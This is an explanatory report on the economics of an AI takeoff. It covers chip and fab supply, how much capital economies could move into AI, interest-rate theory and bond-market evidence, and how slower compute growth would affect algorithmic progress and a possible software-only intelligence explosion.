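Chipmakers have offered Terafab limited help. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has confirmed that Intel will license its 14A process, but Musk's team will build and run the fab, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). TSMC has discussed helping with construction and maintenance in return for renting some of the space, but it won't license its own technology. Tesla is also considering having Intel make its chips if Terafab is late.

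ASML has largely left Terafab's possible order out of its forecasts, and it is already late delivering at least one machine for another order. Musk says ASML and other suppliers have agreed to speed up deliveries to Terafab. But if ASML can't make more machines in total, Terafab will get machines that would otherwise have gone to companies such as TSMC, which would probably make more working chips with each one. Terafab could then reduce the world's supply of compute for a few years before increasing it.

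Terafab eventually aims to produce enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power. The United States uses about half a terawatt of electricity on average. Most of those chips could not run without an enormous expansion of power generation, on Earth or in space.

### Does ownership ease a shortage of capital?

Custom chips can ease a shortage of capital because they provide the same capacity for less money. But chip sellers also help finance their customers. Nvidia and Broadcom have bought shares in Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic money for its chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the interest would be added to the debt rather than paid in cash. Labs that bought fewer chips from these companies would save money but might lose some of this support.

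Owning data centres usually makes the capital shortage worse at first, as the $10 billion example shows. It also leaves the owner with more of the risk. SpaceX has to keep paying for the chips it leases even if Anthropic ends its contract early. Anthropic has a similar problem because its commitments are fixed while its own customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

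A lab that built its own data centres would also look more like the data-centre projects whose borrowing costs have jumped since October. Google can finance its buildings on the strength of its whole business. A lab without that income would often do better to lease from a company that can borrow more cheaply.

Ownership can still save time. A company that controls the site, chips and power can install chips as soon as the electricity is ready, without waiting for a landlord and a cloud company to agree. At a finished gigawatt campus, each month saved is worth about $700 million.

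The total supply of compute grows only if companies find new sources of equipment. Gas engines add some power because they come from different factories than the largest turbines do. But Anthropic mostly bought a place in Caterpillar's queue that another company could have used. Plans like these affect which company gets compute first more than how much the industry gets, so they would probably change who leads a takeoff more than how fast it happens.

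## How much capital could an economy move into AI?

If investors agreed that AI was clearly worth the money, the United States could probably invest about 7% of its output in it within a few years, roughly four times the present share. British investors put a similar share of their country's output into railways in the 1840s, and a government with wartime powers could move several times more. Whether the investment would pay off depends on how much AI raises output. Serious estimates range from half a percentage point of extra annual growth to annual growth of more than 20%.

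### Railways and war production

British railway companies increased their spending on construction from about 1% of national income in 1844 to about 7% in 1847. By then they accounted for around half of all investment in the country and employed about 250,000 labourers. Rising share prices drew the money in. Promoters sold new shares for a small deposit and called for the rest as work went on. Parliament had to approve each line, but it approved far more than investors could pay for.

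When the calls came, many shareholders had to sell other assets or spend less. A poor harvest also forced Britain to pay for imported grain, and in the financial crisis of 1847 merchants and manufacturers struggled to borrow. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the approved lines.

The United States moved far more in the Second World War, mainly by government order. Military spending rose from under 2% of GDP in 1940 to about 37% in 1943. The government stopped the production of civilian cars in early 1942, restricted home building and allocated steel, copper and aluminium to war plants. Private investment fell from about 14% of GDP to 3%. Interest rates hardly changed, because the Federal Reserve held them down while taxes, rationing and war bonds limited what households could spend.

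| Episode | Peak share of national output | Time to get there | What gave way | What moved the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | About 7%, 1847 | 3 years, from about 1% | Other investment, trade credit, shareholders' spending | Share prices and interest rates |
| US war production | About 37%, 1943–44 | 3 years, from under 2% | Cars, housing, most private investment | Government orders, taxes, rationing |
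| US AI investment | About 2% in 2026, still rising | – | Disputed | Share prices, profits and borrowing |

The wartime figure is a poor guide to what the United States could do now. In 1940 about 15% of American workers were unemployed, and output grew by roughly three-quarters over the next four years. The country could therefore spend 37% of its output on the war and still have about as much left for everything else as in 1940. The 2026 economy has little spare capacity, so a similar effort would require cuts to other spending.

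The railway share, 7% of GDP, is a better guide to how much markets can invest without government orders. In the US, that share would be about $2.3 trillion a year, compared with the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs expected companies to invest in AI in 2026. If AI investment grew by 84% a year, as the hyperscalers' capex recently did, it would pass the railway share in a little over two years.

Investment in AI would also build up less lasting capital than investment in railways did. Wachter and Wachter note that American railway track kept growing until 1916, decades after the main construction boom, and that owners eventually abandoned about 63% of it, mostly because cars and highways had replaced it. AI equipment loses perhaps a quarter of its value each year. At that rate, a country that invested 7% of its output in AI equipment every year could never build up a stock worth more than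 28% of a year's output, because at that level all the new spending would go on replacements.

### Why one model recommends $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduces a model in which the best level of investment is much higher. In the model, money buys compute and funds research into better chips and algorithms. Some of the compute trains AI models, and more training compute lets them do more kinds of work. The rest runs "digital workers" that add to output, and part of that output pays for more compute. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime.

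The planner starts spending long before AI produces much, and diverts the resources from ordinary buildings and machines. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Total world investment is only about a quarter of output, so people would have had to give up nearly all other investment or consume far less.

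This is optimal in the model because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce at least that much value. Spending $25 trillion to bring full automation forward by six months would therefore pay for itself, before discounting for the years between the spending and the payoff.

Potlogea and Ho don't think anyone should take the number literally. The model also predicted 23% growth in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. They tried two changes that might explain why real investment is so much lower. The first was to assume that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, but this barely changed the result. The second was to assume that investors also think there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes cut optimal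 investment to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from what the model leaves out. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, explains that the model has no competing companies, prices, wages or interest rates. Its planner weighs the consumption that households give up, but doesn't need lenders to agree to fund the investment. The model also assumes that software can replace people in every task, although much physical work would need robots.

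A planner also has less reason than a private investor to proceed in stages. Epoch AI itself called the $25 trillion result dubious, and expected investors to increase their spending perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each increase. Suppose investors could spend $2.5 trillion on a trial and learn after a year whether full automation was possible, before spending the other $22.5 trillion. They would save $22.5 trillion if it was impossible, but would delay it by a year if it was possible.

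| Who decides | Loss from a year's delay | Better to spend everything at once if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| A planner who counts the whole benefit | $50 trillion | 31% |
| Investors who receive a fifth of the benefit | $10 trillion | 69% |

At even odds, the planner should spend everything at once, while the investors should run the trial. A government that wanted the planner's result would have to pay for much of the expansion itself or guarantee investors against failure.

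### What present spending implies

Wachter and Wachter's estimate of a 2.7-fold boom in AI productivity starts from what companies already spend. In 2022 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capex. If their equipment lost a quarter of its value a year and that spending just replaced the loss, they owned equipment worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they are on course to spend $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. The calculation asks how much larger a stock this could build and maintain:

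(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is what remains of the original stock after a year. The 1.75 is the cost of building each unit of new stock and replacing a quarter of it in each of the next three years. In the model, the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity, so companies should want 2.7 times as much equipment only if each unit of labour in the AI sector becomes 2.7 times as productive.

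That boom alone would add about 5% to US output by 2030. The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | Addition to US output by 2030 | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | $0.4 trillion |
| One | 50% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

In the first row, the original boom is real, but investment still falls to less than half its 2027 level because companies have caught up and only need to replace old equipment. A chipmaker that built for the peak would have far too many fabs.

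If a second boom arrived in 2029, companies in the model would want to invest $5.8 trillion that year, about 18% of US GDP. Construction delays would make investing that much impossible, so the paper assumes companies close a third of the gap each year. But it assumes investors around the world will supply any amount of money at a fixed required return of 15%. The paper therefore estimates how much capital companies would want if AI kept improving, but does not test whether savers would provide it.

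The estimate also depends on companies being right on average. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom could be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds as if it will win most of the market. They repeated the calculation for each company, assuming it expected to be the only survivor. The productivity increase needed to justify the spending ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

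### Why people who expect to be rich save less

Savers might want to provide less just as AI companies wanted more. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to cut back now, and may prefer to borrow. As Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain, borrowers then have to offer savers a higher real interest rate. The simplest version is known as the Ramsey rule:

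r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. When γ is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the interest rate is 3% when growth is 2%, 11% when growth is 10%, and 31% when growth is 30%.

Economists disagree about γ. The range Chow and colleagues cite is equivalent to 0.5 to 5, so growth of 10% could mean a real interest rate of 6% to 51%. Fear of extinction raises the interest rate much as impatience does. If people think there is a 1% chance each year that AI will kill everyone, they have less reason to save, and the rate rises by about one percentage point.

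Even rates this high would discourage investment in chips much less than in houses. If the real rate rose from 3% to 11%, the yearly cost of owning the chip in the earlier example would rise by about a third, while the yearly cost of owning the house would more than double. AI companies could still outbid home builders for capital, and if growth were 10%, they would probably earn enough to pay the higher rates.

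Using inflation-linked bonds and long-term forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that real interest rates have been higher when people expected faster growth. This supports the rule at ordinary growth rates but can't confirm it at 30%. They also describe cases where the rule fails. For example, if growth brings entirely new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects to treating economic growth as a single thing.

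Uncertainty can offset the effect of growth too, because people save more when they might end up poor. With γ equal to 1, the rule subtracts half the variance of growth from the interest rate. If people expected growth of 10% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interest rate would be half a point lower than if they were certain. To cancel the whole rise in the interest rate from 3% to 11%, the standard deviation would have to be 40 points.

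### What bond markets have shown

Long-term interest rates have never been close to what the rule implies for explosive economic growth. In January 2023, in the post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates.

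Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-linked US bonds at 2.7% in May 2026. With the values used above, that implies growth of 1.7% a year. Yields have risen since, but the ten-year yield in early December was only about half a percentage point higher than in mid-July. Even if the whole rise reflected faster expected growth, investors would be expecting only about half a point more growth a year.

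But the yield can be low even if investors think explosive growth is possible. A safe bond is most valuable to people in the futures where they are poorest, so slow-growth futures affect its price more. The table shows the real yield on a 30-year bond when investors expect consumption to grow by either 2% or 10% a year for all 30 years.

| Chance of 10% growth | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
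| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

A 20% chance of three decades of 10% growth would raise the yield by only 0.7 percentage points, and changes in oil prices or government borrowing could easily hide a rise that small. Bond markets in 2026 were therefore good evidence that investors did not confidently expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they thought it very unlikely.

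Yields have also moved in a direction the simple rule doesn't predict. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the Metaculus website expected general AI to arrive sooner.

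Andrews and Farboodi checked that neither a small group of releases nor economic announcements made at the same time explained the result. Still, 30 falls of ten basis points would add up to three percentage points, while ten-year yields ended the period slightly higher than they began. If AI releases lowered yields this much, other news must have pushed them back up.

Read through the simplest theory, the falls mean that a typical release made investors expect slower consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made them less worried about an extreme outcome. It seems odd that good news about AI would do the first. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations:

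- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income, and so want to save more.
- Wealthy owners of AI companies may save much of what they gain, which increases the supply of capital.
- Faster growth may improve the US government's finances, so investors accept a lower yield on its debt.

Models differ on whether interest rates would rise or fall. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it will control, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Maresca later built a model in which the safe rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Wachter and Wachter's calculation, expected long-run growth is about 7%, but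 the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point because that growth is so uncertain.

AI companies might still find capital expensive. In Maresca's later model, the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6 percentage points to more than 20. Wachter and Wachter find an increase of about 3 points. A government might borrow at almost no cost while a lab had to promise its shareholders 20% a year. Government bond yields are therefore an unreliable measure of whether an AI boom is short of capital.

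### Can AI pay for its own expansion?

AI companies would depend less on savers if they could buy more chips with profits from AI. A company that reinvests all its profits grows at its rate of return. At the 15% return in Wachter and Wachter's model, a company would take five years to double its equipment without outside money. To multiply the value of its equipment by 2.2 every year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's compute, it would need a 120% return after depreciation. AI companies have so far expanded much faster than any normal return could support, so they have needed other people's savings or profits from older businesses.

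The loop can also work through the whole economy, since people save part of any extra income that AI brings. Suppose Americans saved a fifth of it, slightly more than the country saves now, and all of this went into AI. Applied to a $32 trillion economy, Wachter and Wachter's scenarios would look like this:

| Further booms | Extra output per year | Extra saving per year | AI investment the model calls for |
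|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.7 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.44 trillion |
| One | $6.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | $18.6 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

Once the extra output arrives, it can pay for roughly all the AI investment in each scenario. Before then, companies have to rely on the savings of an economy of ordinary size, so a capital shortage is most likely early in a takeoff. If people who expected to be rich saved only a tenth of the extra income, the figures in the saving column would halve and the shortage would last longer. If most of the extra income went to wealthy shareholders who saved more than a fifth of it, the shortage would end sooner.

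Automated research could strengthen the loop, since AI that invents better materials or medicines raises output without more AI investment. Chow and colleagues mention growth models in which, under some conditions, automating research leads to infinite output in a finite time. GATE leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, partly because including it would make consumption grow without limit and the planner's problem very hard to solve. The model may therefore underestimate growth, even though its investment figure looks far too high. Research that improves AI algorithms without new chips could also speed up progress, and it needs less capital.

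Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before they make the economy double in a single year. Revenue from each generation of AI would then help pay for the next, and lenders could base their decisions on that revenue instead of on promises.

Revenue so far gives some support to Christiano's view that takeoff will be gradual. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff might think AI's yearly revenue just beforehand could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold range equally likely. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $118 billion a year, so AI has passed through four of the six ranges without a takeoff. Revenue was almost certain to get this high in a gradual takeoff, but had only about a one-in-three chance of getting this high before a sudden one. On these assumptions, the evidence favours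 Christiano's view by about three to one.

Some people who expect a sudden takeoff reject this calculation because they think the takeoff will come from a different kind of AI, so we can learn little about it from the revenue of present systems. Such a system might also need much less capital, if a small group could build it with chips that already exist. $118 billion is still far below Christiano's tens of trillions. If revenue doubled every year, it would take more than six years to reach $10 trillion.

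### The bottlenecks that hold returns down

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the returns will be much smaller than the people building AI expect. In his view, the more capable AI becomes, the more growth depends on whatever AI can't speed up, such as regulators, laws, energy supplies and organisations that are slow to change. Government, health care and education make up much of the US economy, and they adopt new technology slowly. He has suggested that AI will raise annual growth by about half a percentage point.

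After ten years, that would make the US economy about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been, a gain of about $1.6 trillion a year. If AI companies captured a quarter of that gain, they would earn $400 billion a year, far less than the $2 trillion of revenue that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics thought they would need. They could earn more by taking customers from other software companies or by selling abroad. But if Cowen's estimate is right, present spending would be hard to justify, let alone a boom on the scale of Britain's railways.

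GATE also includes bottlenecks, but they are weak. It treats different tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks AI can't do limit the value of those it can. Even so, Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks. Under more cautious assumptions, growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40%.

Much of this comes from letting workers move to other tasks. Suppose AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities, with the model's default setting for how well tasks substitute for one another. The effective workforce would become about 2.5 times as large if the people who used to do those tasks moved to the other 70%, but only 1.7 times as large if they stopped working.

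The bottlenecks Cowen describes are harder to fix by moving workers. A hospital can't run a five-year drug trial in one year by hiring five times as many nurses, and a court may have to hear a case in a fixed order. GATE doesn't model these delays, but it lists regulation among the bottlenecks that may be added later.

Delays like these would hurt investors even if AI eventually transformed the economy. A chip that loses 20% of its value a year is worth about half its original price after three years. If customers took three years to reorganise their work around AI, the companies that had bought chips to serve them would need to replace many of those chips.

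## How much would slower compute growth slow a takeoff?

Halving the growth of compute would probably cut the growth of AI capabilities by nearly half, as long as people still did most of the research. Once AI systems did the research, the effect could be large or small, depending on whether they could keep improving algorithms with the chips they already had. We can therefore be more confident that slower compute growth would delay a takeoff than that it would slow one already under way.

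### Why a chip shortage slows algorithms too

AI models improve because labs train them with more compute and because researchers find better algorithms. A shortage of chips limits training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that it also slows the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

Their model starts with the time horizon at 50% reliability. This depends on training compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A):

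time horizon = F(A × C)

If a new algorithm lets a lab get the same result with half the compute, A doubles. How fast A grows depends on E, the compute a lab uses for experiments:

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, algorithms improve faster and faster at first, but each improvement makes the next one harder. Progress settles at a constant rate when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

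growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If a lab also keeps the same split between training and experiments, C and E grow together, and the result is

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which in this model means that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Halving growth means that each doubling takes twice as long.

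Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. Together, these estimates imply that the time horizon grows about 0.9% for each 1% that compute grows. If compute growth had no effect on algorithms, the time horizon would grow only half as much.

The model leaves out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them and assume the lab keeps hiring at the same pace, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But a lab short of money would probably hire more slowly too, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

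### How well does the model fit?

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured time horizons directly for Llama, though less carefully than usual, and estimated the others from benchmark scores. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks.

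The largest models fell slightly below the line. Meta had trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, so the bigger ones used their compute less efficiently. After an adjustment for this, the slope explained 95% of the variation.

A curve that flattens at higher compute fits even better, at 97%. If that curve is right, each increase in time horizon takes more compute than the last, so slower compute growth causes longer delays. The projected delay for week-long tasks, for example, rises from two years to seven.

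The test supports the link between training compute and time horizons, but it doesn't check the more important assumption, that algorithms improve only as fast as experiments allow.

Recent progress also fits the model less well. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but more recently they have doubled about every four months. The world's stock of AI chips seems to have kept growing 3.3-fold a year, so something besides total compute probably contributed to the faster doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, suspects that labs gained a temporary boost by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute, labs can't keep expanding it faster than their total training compute grows.

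### How long would the delay be?

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending on compute, which implied slower growth from about 2028. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. OpenAI has since raised its spending forecast, so the same method would now give a shorter delay, unless most of the extra money went on higher prices.

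Suppose, for example, that the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours and the horizon doubles every four months. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings, or about 14 months. If compute growth halved immediately, each doubling would take eight months, and reaching the same horizon would take 27 months.

Lead times would delay the effect of a funding squeeze, so the last column of the table assumes that compute grows normally for a year before its growth halves.

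| Target time horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Normal growth | Growth halves now | Growth halves after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 56 months | 44 months |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months | 82 months | 70 months |

With the one-year lag, the capital shortage delays AI's ability to do month-long tasks by less than two months, but delays its ability to do tasks that take ten years of work by almost two and a half years. A shortage can therefore have little visible effect for a year and still cause a long delay later.

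Labs can hide the effect of slower compute growth for longer by giving training runs a bigger share of their chips. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects slower growth to affect a lab's total compute first. The lab could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two, but this would leave less compute for experiments. Algorithmic research would then slow down while new models kept improving for a while.

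### What if a lab lost most of its compute?

The calculations so far end before a takeoff, but the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) continues through one. In the model, AI first learns to do all of a lab's coding. It then matches the best human researchers' taste, meaning their skill at choosing research directions and interpreting experiments. After that, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence, meaning they are far better than the best people at almost every mental task.

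According to a 2026 estimate based on a modified version of this model, a lab whose R&D compute was suddenly cut to a tenth would take about six times as long to go from automated coding to superintelligence as a lab that kept all its R&D compute but never got any more. That is the median estimate, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the lab that kept its compute needed one year, the other would need about six.

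The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls by less than compute. Researchers can drop their least promising experiments, for example. If f is the factor by which research effort falls and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find, the following argument gives the overall slowdown, N:

- In the model, the speed of progress at any given level of capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A lab that advances at 1/N of the normal speed with a tenth of the compute must therefore have algorithms that are 10/N times as efficient.
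- Better algorithms are harder to improve, by a factor of (10/N)^β.
- The total slowdown is the loss of research effort multiplied by this extra difficulty, so N = f × (10/N)^β.

Solving for N gives

N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If ideas barely get harder to find, β is close to 0 and the slowdown is just f. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, better algorithms can't make up for the missing compute, and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten.

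| How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | Slowdown if research effort falls 2.5-fold | Slowdown if research effort falls 5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 4.0 times | 6.3 times |
| 1 | 5.0 times | 7.1 times |
| 2 | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |

The AI Futures Model uses a factor of about 2.5 for research done mainly by people, based on interviews and surveys. During a takeoff, the lab would have plenty of AI researchers but too few chips for their experiments, so losing chips would slow research more. In the simulations, a cut two years before coding is automated causes a median slowdown of about five instead of six.

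Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the current rate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times. The estimate also treats all of a lab's training as one continuous run. If some advances required training a new model from scratch, a lab with few chips would fall further behind.

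### A capital shortage rarely removes chips

A capital shortage leaves existing chips running, so it normally slows the growth of compute instead of shrinking total compute. The tenfold cut is closer to what might happen if a government confiscated a lab's chips or ordered the lab to switch them off.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that compute for experiments triples each year. If its growth halved, a lab's compute would take more than four years to fall to a tenth of the trend.

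| Years after growth changes | Compute as a share of the trend if growth halves | Compute as a share of the trend if growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 11% | 1% |

A lab that stopped paying its leases could lose most of its chips at once. The chips' owners would try to rent them to someone else, probably a rival lab, so frontier AI progress might slow only briefly, even though the bankrupt lab's research would suffer badly.

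### Could AI improve itself without more chips?

The main objection to all these estimates is the possibility of a software-only intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would let a lab run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and these researchers could find better algorithms at an accelerating pace.

Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming, in their main model, that only experiments improve algorithms. In that model, a million extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more compute. They say their forecast applies only until a software-only explosion begins, if one ever does.

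Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions under which such an explosion could happen. In their model, AI can do everything a human researcher does, and the number of AI researchers a lab can run on its existing chips rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Whether an explosion is possible depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labs can substitute researchers for experiments. It is the percentage by which labs increase compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

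| σ | What it means | Condition for a software-only explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Extra researchers soon run out of useful work without more experiments | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve (β below 0) |
| Exactly 1 | Extra researchers always help, but less and less | (λ ÷ β) × the weight of labour in research exceeds 1 |
| Above 1 | Researchers can largely replace experiments | λ ÷ β exceeds 1 |

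The estimate that puts OpenAI's λ ÷ β at 0.95 also puts labour's weight at about two-thirds. On those figures, OpenAI would be just short of an explosion if researchers could easily replace experiments, and well short, at 0.64, if σ were exactly 1. If the estimate of λ ÷ β were 10% too low, there would be an explosion in the first case.

If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion is much less plausible. It would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improved, and if they did, even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion.

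### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and Whitfill and Wu looked at how much the labs increased compute per employee in response.

Two versions of the model give opposite results. In the version based on total research compute, σ is about 2.6, so researchers can easily replace compute. The other version counts experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs. These experiments get more expensive as models grow. In this version, σ is about zero, so extra researchers are useless without more of these experiments.

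Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. They also had little information on research compute, so they assumed that every lab's research compute was a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed over ten years.

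This assumption is especially a problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed, even though labs hired many more people. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered σ from 2.6 to 0.89. The paper describes its alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, where compute limits what extra researchers can do.

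More direct evidence comes from a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found some improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of AI use and experiments, which suggests they had run out of easy ideas. This was a single run on a small model, and better agents might find ideas that these missed.

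A takeoff could also change the kind of research that labs do. Eli Lifland, who helped develop the AI Futures Model, points out that a lab with vast amounts of AI labour could concentrate on research that needs few experiments. Past data can't show how productive this would be, because labs have never had so much labour per chip.

### Algorithms that need large computers

Even if AI found better algorithms, a lab might need more chips to benefit from them. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, came from innovations that save a larger proportion of compute as the amount of compute increases. Many of the innovations the researchers tested saved the same proportion at any scale, but together these accounted for less than a tenth of the total gain.

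Experiments in Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* on a small version of the language model GPT-2 suggest that key algorithmic advances help mainly when a lab has a lot of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this matters:

capability = (the smaller of A and C) × C

Suppose a lab's compute stays at 10 units. Better algorithms raise its capability until A reaches 10 and capability reaches 100. After that, further algorithmic improvements make no difference until the lab gets more chips. If its compute doubled to 20, its maximum capability would rise to 400.

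In a world like this, AI researchers would soon reach the limit of what a fixed stock of chips allowed, and a capital shortage could stop a takeoff. But labs may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have them. If they expected a long shortage, they could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that these findings could support an argument either for or against a software-only explosion. Forethought considers them moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic research wouldn't work without limits on compute. With more chips, labs would get more out of algorithms they already had. For the same reason, a shortage of chips would reduce the benefit of some algorithms labs have already found.

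### How strong is the feedback now?

AI already speeds up AI research to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or more human researchers. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability)

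Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first number is about 1. The third is about 6.5, based on how scores rise with compute on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index increases research effort by more than about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

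The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear benefit for engineers when Anthropic released it in February 2025. In a more recent survey, Anthropic engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point, compounded over 16 points.

Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineers' work is only one input to research. If the true gain was twofold, the estimate would be about 4% per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

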